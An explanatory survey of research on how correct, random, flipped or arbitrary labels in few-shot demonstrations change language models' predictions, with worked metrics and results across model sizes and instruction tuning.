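# How the labels of few-shot examples change a language model's predictions, and what this means for prompt safety

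## Labelled examples in a prompt and how their effect is measured

A language model does in-context learning when it performs a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to its weights. This became a standard way of using language models after OpenAI demonstrated it with GPT-3 in 2020. Each worked example in the prompt is called a demonstration and consists of an input and its label. The prompt ends with the query, a new input that the model must label. The short prompt below is for judging film reviews. Its demonstrations have gold labels, which are the labels that a dataset's annotators treat as correct.

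```
Review: A warm and funny film.           Label: positive
Review: Two hours of tedium.             Label: negative
Review: The cast is superb.              Label: positive
Review: The plot makes no sense.         Label: negative
Review: I would happily watch it again.  Label:
```

And here is the same prompt with flipped labels:

```
Review: A warm and funny film.           Label: negative
Review: Two hours of tedium.             Label: positive
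Review: The cast is superb.              Label: negative
Review: The plot makes no sense.         Label: positive
Review: I would happily watch it again.  Label:
```

A model that answers "positive" to the gold prompt can evidently do the task, but the answer does not reveal how, because the demonstrations and the ordinary meaning of the word point the same way. In the flipped prompt they point in opposite directions. "Positive" now suggests that the model has gone by the meaning of the word, and "negative" that it has taken its rule from the demonstrations. (It may also have misread the review, which is why experimenters run hundreds of queries and not one.)

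The demonstrations compete with the model's prior, which is the answer it favours from its training and the meaning of the label words before the demonstrations have any effect. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, call this the "pre-training preference" and measure it from the model's zero-shot predictions, which are made without demonstrations. This measure is a little rough, because without demonstrations the prompt may also leave the form of the answer unclear. When Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct film reviews with only an instruction, 12.2% of the answers matched neither label.

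Whether a model follows its prior or the demonstrations affects prompt safety, which is whether a system stays correct and secure when part of its prompt is wrong or comes from someone untrusted. A deployed classifier may pick its demonstrations automatically from an example pool, a stored set of labelled texts, so an annotator's mistake or a planted label can end up in the prompt. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) found that when 30% of the pool had wrong labels, one hosted classifier lost 7.0 points of accuracy and six others lost an average of 12.6.

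### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on tasks phrased as instructions, as have nearly all the models that the public uses. Demonstrations matter more for a base model. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on training a language model, notes that base models follow instructions less well and rely heavily on demonstrations to establish the output format. Its evaluators therefore end every query exactly as the demonstrations end, because a different ending would break the pattern the model is supposed to continue.

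Measuring how instruction tuning affects a model's tendency to follow the labels in its prompt requires two models that differ only in that tuning. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared such a pair, Google's PaLM and its instruction-tuned version Flan-PaLM, at three sizes. They left out the comparison of GPT-3 with InstructGPT because they could not tell whether instruction tuning was the only difference between them.

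### Six ways to set the labels

Researchers change only the labels of the demonstrations and keep the inputs and the query fixed. The model's label sensitivity is how much its predictions then change.

| Labels | In a sentiment task | What the condition isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Each review has its correct label | Nothing: prior and demonstrations work together |
| Random | Chance decides between "positive" and "negative" for each review | What the model gets from the format, the kind of text and the label words, without correct pairings |
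| Partly flipped | A chosen share of the labels is wrong | How far answers move as the share of errors grows |
| Fully flipped | "Positive" and "negative" change places throughout | Which side wins when prior and demonstrations disagree |
| Unrelated | "Foo" and "bar" stand in for the two classes | Learning from the pairings when the label words give no help |
| All the same | Every review has the same label | The pull of a label that has no rival in the prompt |

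The random condition comes from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, who drew each label uniformly from the task's label set and found that accuracy barely suffered. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, supplied the theory. They separate task recognition, in which the model works out which familiar task it faces and applies its prior, from task learning, in which it picks up a new mapping from inputs to labels. A model that only recognises the task satisfies

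p(label | query, input–label pairs) = p(label | query, inputs, labels)

where the right-hand side lists the inputs and the labels separately, with no record of which went with which. On this view random labels measure recognition and unrelated labels measure learning. The first half of that needs some care. A model that does learn from pairings will also learn from false ones, so its score with random labels is recognition less whatever harm the noise has done.

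Unrelated labels are difficult to use because few symbols are truly neutral. Pan and colleagues found that even "0" leans towards the negative class, so they drew a new assignment of symbols to classes for every prompt and removed any wording that described the task. Kossen and colleagues tested their A/B labels both ways round and found that the models learned both assignments about equally easily.

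To test partly incorrect labels, Min and colleagues set the share of correct labels to a%. Of k demonstrations, k × a/100 keep their gold label, and each of the others gets a wrong label chosen at random. With 16 demonstrations and a = 75, twelve labels are correct and four are wrong.

In a two-class task, assigning labels uniformly at random is equivalent, on average, to flipping half of them, because each random label has a 50% chance of being correct. Individual prompts vary, and with 16 demonstrations, only about one set of random labels in five has exactly eight correct. With four classes, a random label is correct a quarter of the time, so 75% of random labels are wrong on average. The proportion of correct labels also depends on the distribution they are drawn from. If 80% of a dataset's reviews are positive and the experimenter draws labels in that same proportion, 68% of them will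 be correct on average (0.8² + 0.2²).

Flipping also needs a rule when there are more than two classes. Kossen and colleagues rotate the labels, so that in a news-topic task "world" becomes "sports", "sports" becomes "business", and so on. For financial news marked negative, neutral or positive, rotation is harder for the model than a plain reversal, which would leave "neutral" unchanged. The text around the demonstrations can also affect the result. Krishna Kumar puts an instruction to classify the sentiment as POS or NEG above the flipped examples, so they contradict an explicit request as well as the meaning of the label words.

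Giving every demonstration the same label has a very different effect from labelling demonstrations at random. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations that all carried the label opposite to the query's correct one. Accuracy fell to 12% or less in every model. Random labelling almost never produces such a prompt, because eight random choices between two labels all agree less than 1% of the time, so both labels nearly always appear in the prompt. Liu reports accuracy only for queries of the class missing from the demonstrations. Models trivially get queries of the other class right, so averaging the two classes would give roughly 50% and hide the collapse.

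### Reading an accuracy score

Accuracy is the share of queries on which the model's answer matches the target label:

accuracy = matching answers / queries counted

Papers differ in which answers they count as correct and in how they treat answers that match no label. When Wei and colleagues flip the labels in the demonstrations, they still score against the gold labels, so a model that follows the flipped labels scores low, whereas Kossen and colleagues score against the flipped labels, so the same model scores high. Krishna Kumar drops answers that match no label from the denominator, while Liu checks only which of the two label words has the higher probability, even if the model would have written something else.

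Take a two-class test with equal numbers of each class, gold labels as targets, and a model that is 90% accurate when its demonstrations are correct. Write a for that accuracy and f for the share of queries on which flipped demonstrations make the model reverse its answer. If reversals are as likely on its right answers as on its wrong ones, then

accuracy under a full flip = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f

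A model that ignores the flip (f = 0) still scores 90%. One that follows it perfectly (f = 1) scores 10%, because it reverses every answer and only the 10% that would have been wrong become right. Scoring 10%, though far below chance, therefore takes the same ability to tell good reviews from bad ones as scoring 90%.

Accuracy fails as a measure in the middle of the scale, where different kinds of behaviour produce the same score. A model can score 50% by firmly following the demonstrations on half the queries and its prior on the other half, by answering at random, or by answering "positive" to everything. Krishna Kumar reports that on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% with eight gold demonstrations and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. The formula gives an f of about 0.53 for these scores. Krishna Kumar calls the outputs incoherent, and perhaps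 they were, but a model that reversed about half its answers with full confidence would have produced the same score.

Krishna Kumar also reports "prompt alignment", the share of answers that match the label the demonstrations imply. With two classes this adds no information, because it is just 100% minus the share that match the gold label (on SST-2, 52.6% and 47.4%). It does help with three classes. On MNLI, where the model must say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, 58.9% of answers matched the gold label, 27.0% matched the rotated one, and the remaining 14.1% matched neither. The same paper's "semantic override rate" counts answers that match both the gold label and its flipped counterpart. Those two labels always differ, so the rate is zero for any model, and the paper's finding that it is "exactly zero" is not evidence about small models.

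### Log-likelihood, entropy and margin

A model produces a probability for every possible next token, and accuracy throws most of that away. To recover it, researchers take the probabilities of the label words and usually rescale them to sum to one. (The bookkeeping is fussier than it sounds. Falcon's tokenizer has one code for "positive" after a space and another for "positive" without one, and Kossen and colleagues warn that such details, handled wrongly, can degrade results significantly.) With N queries and natural logarithms, the measures are:

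log-likelihood = (1/N) Σ log p(correct label)

entropy = −Σ p(label) log p(label), summed over the labels and averaged over queries

margin = log p(correct label) − log p(other label)

Log-likelihood is at best zero and drops steeply when the model is confidently wrong. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability across the labels, not whether its predictions are correct. It can still help explain an accuracy of 50%. With two classes, entropy is 0.69 if the model rates both labels equally likely on every query, and near zero if it answers confidently but follows its prior on some queries and the demonstrations on others.

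Now suppose that wrong labels in the prompt lower a model's probability for the correct answer from 0.95 to 0.60.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct label | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Counts as correct | yes | yes |
| Log-likelihood | −0.05 | −0.51 |
| Entropy | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Margin, in nats | 2.94 | 0.41 |

If this happened on every query, accuracy would not change, even though the model had gone from near certainty to a weak preference that a little more bad evidence could reverse. Kossen and colleagues based their study on probabilities because they found that accuracy saturates after a few demonstrations while the probabilities keep changing. They compare each score with a baseline that always predicts the class frequencies. For two equal classes, the baseline has 50% accuracy and a log-likelihood of −0.69. For an 80/20 split, it has 80% accuracy and a log-likelihood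 of −0.50, so a classifier with 75% accuracy on such data does worse than the baseline.

The unit of the margin is the nat, one natural-log unit. A margin of 2 nats means that the model prefers the correct label by a factor of about seven. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, use margins to divide a prediction between demonstrations and word meaning. They run each prompt with natural and with flipped labels, and in the flipped version they count as correct the label that the demonstrations imply. Word meaning then helps the margin in one version and hurts it in the other, so that

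part that follows the demonstrations = (natural margin + flipped margin) / 2

part that follows word meaning = (natural margin − flipped margin) / 2

For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the margins were 6.74 and 1.05 nats, which gives 3.90 nats for the demonstrations and 2.85 for word meaning. This calculation can be done for any two margins, but treating the results as separate influences assumes that they simply add and that the demonstrations have an equally strong effect in both versions.

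### The slope of accuracy against correct labels

Comparing gold with random labels uses only two points on a scale. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, vary the share of correct labels, s, and fit a straight line to the resulting performance, y:

y = β₀ + β₁s

The slope β₁ is their label-correctness sensitivity. In the worked example, a model that goes from 10% to 90% accuracy as s goes from none to all has an average slope of 0.8, and one that ignores the labels has a slope of zero. Across 17 datasets, Yoo and colleagues found an average slope of about 0.309, or roughly a third of a point of accuracy for each percentage point of correct labels. At that rate, mislabelling 30% of the demonstrations would lower accuracy by about nine points. The slopes varied widely, from slightly negative to 0.815 on a hate-speech dataset.

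A low slope can mean that the model resists bad labels, or only that it cannot do the task. If accuracy is near chance with gold labels, it has little room to fall. Yoo and colleagues found that the models struggled to classify anything on the tasks with slopes below 0.1. Fitting a straight line also hides sudden drops in accuracy. In one of Liu's tests, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42% when seven of eight demonstrations had the misleading label and 0% when all eight did.

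To put different tasks on one scale, Yoo and colleagues add the ground-truth label effect ratio:

GLER = (accuracy with gold labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with gold labels − zero-shot accuracy)

If a model scores 80% with gold labels, 75% with random ones and 60% with no demonstrations, the ratio is 5/20, or 0.25, which means a quarter of the benefit of the demonstrations depended on correct labels. Yoo and colleagues clip the ratio to lie between 0 and 1. The ratio is unstable when the scores with gold labels and with no demonstrations are close, because the denominator is then close to zero.

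## What random labels do to accuracy and confidence

Min and colleagues tested whether few-shot prompting needs correct labels, as supervised training does. They used six language models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion), and applied two methods to each. In the direct method, the model receives the demonstrations and the query, and its answer is the label to which it assigns the highest probability. The channel method puts each candidate label in front of the query in turn and picks the one that makes the query's text most probable.

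The experiments covered 16 classification datasets and 10 multiple-choice datasets. Every prompt had 16 demonstrations chosen at random from the training data, and the researchers repeated each test with five different selections. For GPT-3 and one other large model, limited resources restricted them to six datasets and three selections. They scored classification by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

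Replacing gold labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The results were similar whether the prompts used bare templates or ones written by hand for each dataset. The loss was smaller when the random labels were drawn in each dataset's own class proportions, partly because more of them were then correct.

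The researchers then made every label wrong. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large trained further on many tasks in few-shot form, still kept 92% of what demonstrations had added to its classification score, and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% in multiple choice. But its classification score fell by nearly 10 points, though it still did better than with no demonstrations. The effect also varied by dataset. On Financial PhraseBank, a set of sentences from financial news, even random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

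### Format, label set and input text

If correct pairings of inputs and labels add so little, the benefit of demonstrations must come from something else in them. To find it, Min and colleagues removed other parts of the demonstrations and tested MetaICL and GPT-J on nine of the datasets.

| Change to the demonstrations | What the prompt loses | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from an unrelated corpus replace the inputs | The kind of text the task uses | 3 to 16 points worse than ordinary random labels, except for MetaICL with the direct method |
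| Random English words replace the labels | The set of possible answers | 5 to 16 points worse with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
| Inputs stand alone, without labels | The input–label format and the set of answers | About as bad as no demonstrations, or worse |
| Labels stand alone, without inputs | The input–label format and the kind of text | About as bad as no demonstrations, or worse |

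The two methods differ in the second row because the direct method requires the model to produce the label, and having seen which labels are available helps it do so. With the channel method, the experimenter supplies the labels and the model only has to score the text.

The format of the examples accounted for a surprisingly large share of the gain. With the direct method, MetaICL kept 95% of its gain in classification when its prompt contained only random sentences, each paired at random with one of the task's labels, so that none of the examples was correct or even relevant.

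According to the paper, the model has already learned from ordinary text that praise goes with the word "positive". The demonstrations help it identify the task and the expected form of answer, and it then relies on what it had already learned. The paper concludes that language models do not learn new tasks at test time, if learning strictly means picking up from the prompt which inputs go with which labels. It allows that they do learn in a looser sense, because they adapt to the text, the labels and the format. It also concludes that someone with unlabelled texts could attach random labels to them and get nearly the performance of a properly labelled prompt.

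### Large differences between tasks and prompts

That advice would have failed badly on some datasets. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo and colleagues report that GPT-J's accuracy on a hate-speech dataset differed by up to 80 points between correct labels and entirely wrong ones. They found similar cases with GPT-3 and on TREC, a dataset for classifying questions by the kind of answer they call for.

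They objected to the earlier conclusion for two reasons. Averaging over datasets hides the ones where labels matter a great deal, and the choice of settings had made the effect look small. Random labels did little harm with the channel method, macro-F1 and the five classification datasets that Min and colleagues had used for their follow-up tests. The harm was much greater with the direct method, plain accuracy and all 17 datasets, which is an equally reasonable way to run the experiment.

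On average, the channel method lowered label sensitivity while keeping accuracy at a similar level. Calibration, which adjusts the probabilities of the label words before one is chosen, also lowered sensitivity on average and generally raised accuracy. Yoo and colleagues say that the wordiness of the prompt template and the size of the model also control how much wrong labels hurt performance.

The two papers also differ on the average loss. The slope of 0.309 that Yoo and colleagues measured implies a loss of about 15 points in a two-class task, where half of all random labels are wrong. That is about six times the loss in the first study. Part of the gap comes from a difference in method. Min and colleagues pointed out that they had drawn labels at random, whereas an early version of the reply had estimated the random-label score by interpolating from prompts with negated labels. The objection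 is reasonable, because entirely wrong labels in a two-class task follow a consistent false rule, while random labels follow none. But the general claim still fails, because GPT-J lost 14 points on Financial PhraseBank with labels that really were random.

### Confidence falls before accuracy does

Kossen and colleagues repeated the experiment using the models' predicted probabilities. They tested models from the Llama, Llama-2 and Falcon families on nine classification tasks, with random labels drawn from each training set. They also varied the number of demonstrations from none to as many as would fit in the prompt. This required only one pass over each long prompt, because a language model predicts every token of its input from the tokens before it. The pass gives a prediction for the second demonstration's label after one example, for the third's after two, and so on. The researchers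 averaged these predictions over 500 random sets of demonstrations.

When a model given gold labels did better than guessing, random labels almost always lowered its log-likelihood. The table gives some of these drops, in nats, at the largest number of demonstrations. SST-2 is the film-review task, AG News has four news topics, and RTE is the task of judging whether one text implies another.

| Model | SST-2 | AG News | RTE |
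|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.20 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

A loss of 0.51 nats means that the geometric mean probability of the correct label fell to about 60% of its earlier value. Accuracy can stay the same when this happens. In the Falcon models on SST-2, log-likelihood got worse and entropy rose, but only Falcon-40B lost much accuracy. The Llama models lost accuracy more often, and sometimes fell to chance. The tiny losses on RTE are mostly uninformative, since the smaller models could hardly do that task even with gold labels.

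A model that learns from the labels in its prompt should become less sure of its answers when those labels have nothing to do with the texts. These losses are therefore good evidence that the models use how texts and labels are paired.

The results agree with the first study in one respect, because demonstrations with random labels still improved log-likelihood for some smaller models compared with no demonstrations. Gold labels improved log-likelihood more. Kossen and colleagues attribute the improvement from random labels to the model recognising the task, as Min and colleagues would.

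Kossen and colleagues offer four reasons why the 2022 experiment had found so little:

- It measured only accuracy and F1, not probabilities.
- It used 16 demonstrations, and the harm from random labels grows as the prompt gets longer.
- Only one of its models, GPT-3, had more than 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more to random labels.
- Some of its tasks may have been so hard for the models that they were close to guessing anyway.

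The second reason needs a qualification, because Min and colleagues did try between 4 and 32 demonstrations and found a loss of only 0.8 to 1.6 points almost throughout. But they ran that check with MetaICL for classification and GPT-J for multiple choice, where even entirely wrong labels had hardly lowered performance. The check therefore provides little evidence about GPT-J in classification, where wrong labels had made a difference. The original paper supports the fourth reason. According to one of its footnotes, GPT-2, GPT-J and a 6.7-billion-parameter model, all with the direct method, were not significantly better than random guessing on many of the classification datasets. Including such models in an average makes labels look less important than they are.

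The newer evidence is also incomplete, because Kossen and colleagues tested no models trained with human feedback, which are the kind most people use. They also looked only at tasks with a fixed set of labels. They suggest that labels may well matter less in question answering, since the answer to one question often gives little help with the next.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan and colleagues' distinction between task recognition and task learning explains how both sides could be partly right. Random labels impair task learning but don't prevent task recognition, and most prompts probably involve both processes.

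To see how each ability develops, they tested GPT-3, Llama and Meta's OPT models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 datasets. Even the smallest models showed some recognition. With only eight randomly labelled demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points and the smallest OPT model by about 5. Larger models and longer prompts barely changed scores with random labels, but they raised scores with unrelated labels, which measure learning. Given 16 demonstrations labelled with arbitrary digits, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as they had with gold labels. Learning developed more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

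Pan and colleagues take the flat line to mean that recognition doesn't improve with scale, but it could also occur if larger models have better priors and absorb more from false pairings, and the two changes cancel out. They also call the difference between gold and random labels insignificant for small models with few demonstrations. Kossen and colleagues dispute this because log-likelihood often falls in small models too.

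The clearest evidence of learning comes from a task that was new to the models. Kossen and colleagues took private messages that two of them had exchanged and asked language models which of the two had written each one. The messages had never been public, so the models couldn't have seen them in training or known either person's private style. Llama-2's accuracy and log-likelihood rose as it saw more labelled messages, and the larger versions did better. Only one model tested, the instruction-tuned Falcon-7B, did no better than guessing.

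Recognition could not produce this result. Suppose a prompt has ten messages from each of two authors. Swapping the authors' labels throughout changes only which label goes with which message. A model that ignored the pairings would give the same answer in both versions, so it would be right in one and wrong in the other. Its accuracy across the two would be exactly 50%, however much it knew about writing style in general. (This assumes that the labels themselves give no hint, as a real name might if the messages greeted people by name.) To do consistently better, a model has to get the connection between style and author from the labelled examples.

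Pan and colleagues admit that what they call learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps an unfamiliar pattern back to concepts from its training. *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (2024) has some evidence for this. Its experiments changed either the prompts or the responses of familiar tasks. When the responses changed, models could still learn the task from demonstrations, so they were doing more than selecting a task they already had. They did substantially worse when the prompts changed, although a general-purpose learning algorithm should have handled both changes about equally well. The paper suggests that models build the new task by combining simpler ones, and it identifies a sequence of simple tasks that would produce it. If so, the models still learned something new from the private messages, but they built it from familiar parts, such as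 features of style.

The two abilities may also interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked both during pre-training and found that they compete. The model was worse at in-context learning when the competition was stronger.

### The same examples used for fine-tuning

The original result was surprising because it contrasted with supervised training, but Min and colleagues did not train a model on the same wrong labels. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning*. They used 16 labelled examples with each of three models (GPT2-Large, GPT2-XL and GPT-J), once as demonstrations in a prompt and once as data for fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. They made 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the labels wrong and averaged macro-F1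 over six datasets. The last two columns of the table below give the slope of the score against the share of correct labels.

| Model | Fine-tuned: all correct → all wrong | In context: all correct → all wrong | Slope, fine-tuned | Slope, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 47.1 → 28.9 | 37.9 → 29.4 | 0.174 | 0.094 |
| GPT2-XL | 45.6 → 28.0 | 40.0 → 33.5 | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| GPT-J | 44.8 → 25.4 | 47.3 → 29.4 | 0.198 | 0.187 |

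In the two GPT-2 models, in-context learning was about half as sensitive to wrong labels as fine-tuning. In GPT-J, the difference almost disappeared. This fits the first study, where GPT-J was the model that was affected by wrong labels, and it suggests that the well-known insensitivity of in-context learning to wrong labels was partly due to weak models.

Another part of the explanation is that the GPT-2 models' scores had less room to fall. With correct demonstrations, GPT2-Large scored 37.9, nine points below its fine-tuned version. On the two-class tasks, the three models averaged between 46 and 54 with correct demonstrations, while random guessing between two equally common classes gives about 50. They could hardly do those tasks, and fine-tuning on 16 examples didn't help much either. The differences between random seeds were also large. A slope measured under these conditions is weak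 evidence about a model that does the task well.

The tasks with three or more classes are more informative. When every label was wrong, fine-tuned GPT-J scored 12.4 on these tasks and prompted GPT-J scored 20.9. Fine-tuning had presumably trained the model to avoid the correct answer, while the prompted model could still use its prior. Demonstrations therefore seem to leave a model with some protection that fine-tuning removes, even where the average slopes are nearly equal.

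### Newer models and what remains of the claim

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 don't support the general claim that random labels barely hurt. Liu repeated the random-label condition on three newer base models, which had to read a short description and answer dog, cat, bird or fish. The models scored between 78% and 92% with eight correctly labelled demonstrations, balanced across the classes, and between 45% and 73% with random labels. Accuracy fell by only 5 points in Llama-3.2-1B but by 32 in Pythia-1B. In Qwen3-8B, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 0.82 to 0.31.

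Liu nevertheless opens by repeating that random labels barely hurt, and attributes the damage to a restricted vocabulary of answers rather than to label noise. But if each of the eight labels is drawn independently from four, the correct answer is missing from only about one prompt in ten (0.75⁸), too few to explain a 32-point loss. Wrong pairings of inputs and labels seem a more likely cause, and random labels produce more of them with four classes than with two.

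There is also evidence against the finding that demonstrations with entirely wrong labels are better than none. When Krishna Kumar reversed or rotated every label, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 52.8% over eight datasets, against 69.5% with an instruction alone. Wrongly labelled demonstrations helped only on QQP, a dataset for judging whether two questions mean the same thing, where the model scored 71.6% with them and 40.6% without demonstrations. Modern instruction-tuned models can usually infer the task from the instruction, so the format of the demonstrations helps less, and wrong labels can easily lower accuracy by more than the format raises it.

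Labels also matter in systems that retrieve demonstrations similar to the query. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had language models classify political texts using such examples. When they swapped the labels of two categories but kept the retrieved texts and their order fixed, the models' predictions moved towards the swapped labels. In the retrieval system that Bodner tested, making 30% of the pool's labels wrong at random lowered one hosted classifier's score by 3.9 points, and label errors between easily confused classes lowered it by more.

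The original claim also held that much of the benefit of demonstrations comes from the label set, format and kind of text they show, and this half has held up much better. In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) divided the benefit for four general-purpose models into three parts: keeping to the permitted labels, answering in the right format, and telling the classes apart. Demonstrations helped a lot with the first two and only marginally with the third. On format, *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit advertising, found that a Mistral model performed worse with 32 unlabelled examples than with none. Examples with abstract labels gave better results than no examples, and meaningful labels gave better results still.

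The label set has an even stronger effect than the first study suggested. In one of Liu's tests, the demonstrations described animals but had nonsense labels drawn from five words, including "foo" and "vex". Four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog", the correct answer. In the four-way task, removing "dog" from the labels but keeping the other three animals cut the probability Qwen3-8B gave to "dog" from 0.82 to 0.41.

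The best new evidence on how the kind of text in demonstrations affects predictions comes from prompts whose labels are all correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited film-review sentences so that "I can say" became "I can't say", and changed the labels to match the new meaning. They put 32 demonstrations in each prompt, along with an explicit instruction to do sentiment analysis, and replaced between a quarter and all of the demonstrations with edited ones. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell across model families and sizes, in some cases below the score with no demonstrations. The researchers attribute this to the model treating reversal as part of the task when the prompt is full of negated sentences, and then applying it to reviews that contain no negation.

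## Flipped labels, model size and instruction tuning

Flipped labels give a model a new rule that contradicts what the label words mean, whereas random labels only weaken the evidence in the prompt. The model's answers to prompts with flipped labels therefore show whether its prior or the demonstrations influence it more.

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Lu and colleagues concluded that the labels in demonstrations override what a model learned in pretraining only if the model is large. Later experiments found no such sharp divide, and small models respond to flipped labels too. In the one model family where researchers have measured the influence of both demonstrations and pretraining at several sizes, the balance between them shifts gradually with size.

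### Five model families under a full flip

The four GPT-3 models are thought to range from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. InstructGPT is OpenAI's family of instruction-tuned models, and Codex is its family of models for writing code. The sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models are not public, so the researchers assumed a size order within each family. PaLM and Flan-PaLM each came in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

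Every prompt had 16 demonstrations per class, newly selected for each query, and each dataset supplied 100 queries. The researchers used seven datasets but left TREC out of the flipping test because it has six classes, and left RTE out for PaLM because its prompts were too long. They flipped a growing share of the labels, from none to all, and always scored the model's predictions against the gold labels. Accuracy well below 50% therefore means that the model is following the flipped labels.

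The InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with gold labels to 22.5% when every label was wrong. Rearranging the earlier formula for a full flip, where a is accuracy with gold labels, gives the share of answers that the model reversed:

f = (a − accuracy under the flip) / (2a − 1)

which comes to about 84% for this model. PaLM fell as low as 31%. GPT-3 dropped to about the level of guessing and stopped there, and no Flan-PaLM model went clearly below that level. The accuracy of the smaller models stayed fairly flat. Five or six hundred queries lie behind each average, so sampling error is only about two points and cannot explain the low scores.

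Wei, Lu and colleagues called the ability to override a prior "emergent", meaning that it is absent in small models and appears in large ones. The largest GPT-3 model is hard to reconcile with this claim, because it has 175 billion parameters and did not override its prior. The researchers counted every GPT-3 model as small because all four behaved alike, but that defines size by the behaviour that size is supposed to explain. A simpler explanation is that this model was bad at some of the tasks. Even with gold labels, it performed at about chance on QQP and RTE, and a model that can't tell two classes apart can't reverse them when the labels are flipped. The largest InstructGPT and Codex models scored above 80% on both tasks with gold labels.

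PaLM offers a cleaner comparison, though of only three models, since they had the same training data and procedure and differed only in size. One dataset, SUBJ, broke the pattern. On this dataset, where the model must tell subjective sentences from objective ones, accuracy fell in every model of every family, including the smallest. The researchers could not say why. Perhaps "subjective" and "objective" give a model a weaker prior than "positive" and "negative".

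### Learning a rule and overriding a word

A model might fail to follow flipped labels because it cannot learn a rule from demonstrations, or because it learns the rule but the usual meaning of the label words outweighs it. Wei, Lu and colleagues distinguished these explanations by replacing the labels with "foo" and "bar", which removes most of the conflict between the rule and the words' meaning.

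Larger models lost little accuracy from the change, while smaller ones lost much more. On RTE, with eight demonstrations per class, the two smaller PaLM models were near chance and the largest was well above it. The two smaller Codex models were near chance on both RTE and a hate-speech dataset, while the largest scored above 80% on each. The model size needed to beat chance depends on the task, since even small models did so with few demonstrations on easier tasks, such as classifying film reviews and financial news.

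Nearly every model did better with unrelated labels than with flipped ones when the researchers scored both against the rule in the prompt. The gap was widest in medium-sized models, reaching 74 points on SST-2 for the InstructGPT model text-curie-001. This model could learn from the demonstrations which reviews went with which symbol, but it failed to apply the same distinction when the labels were real words with the opposite meaning. Its failure to follow the flipped labels is therefore evidence of a strong prior rather than an inability to learn.

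Several checks suggest that models learned from the pairings. With the largest Codex model, digits, letters and names of fruit mostly worked about as well as "foo" and "bar", and swapping which symbol stood for which class usually made little difference. When the researchers replaced every word of the inputs with another word from the prompt, even the largest models did no better than guessing on almost every dataset, as expected if they had been using the content of the texts.

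The wording around the examples affected small models more than large ones. Changing "Input" and "Output" to terms that described the task, such as "Review" and "Sentiment", lowered the smallest Codex model's accuracy with unrelated labels on all three datasets tested. The largest Codex model was relatively unaffected. Words about sentiment may have made the small model rely more on its prior, even though the labels had no connection to that prior.

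The effect of model size differed between Codex and PaLM in a test where each input was a list of numbers and the label depended on whether a hidden weighted sum exceeded a threshold. With 16 numbers per list, the largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points and the smaller ones by no more than 9. In tests with up to eight numbers per list, PaLM's accuracy hardly depended on its size. The researchers concluded that some difference other than size between the Codex models must matter for this task.

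### Small models respond, with less certainty

Kossen and colleagues disputed both halves of the 2023 conclusion. They gave Llama, Llama-2 and Falcon models with 7 billion parameters or more as many flipped-label demonstrations as would fit in the prompt. The small models did change their predictions. The large models did too, but they remained less certain of the flipped labels than of the gold ones, so they had not fully overcome their priors.

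The table shows how much entropy, in nats, the label flip added at the longest prompts. The maximum entropy is 0.69 for the two-class tasks, SST-2 and Subj (also written SUBJ), and 1.39 for the four-class AG News.

| Model | SST-2 | Subj | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.52 | −0.01 | 0.75 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.17 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

On SST-2, the gap is much smaller in the largest model. On AG News, it grows with model size. This may be partly because larger models are more certain with gold labels, and because rotating four topics is a harder rule than swapping two. Subj again differs from the other tasks. It has almost no gap, which fits the idea that its label words produce only a weak prior.

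The models learned A/B labels more slowly than gold labels but faster than flipped ones. One would expect this order if the models' prior helps them learn gold labels, has no effect on A/B labels and hinders learning flipped ones. Kossen and colleagues also told the models that the labels were flipped. This improved predictions when there were few demonstrations, but not in longer prompts.

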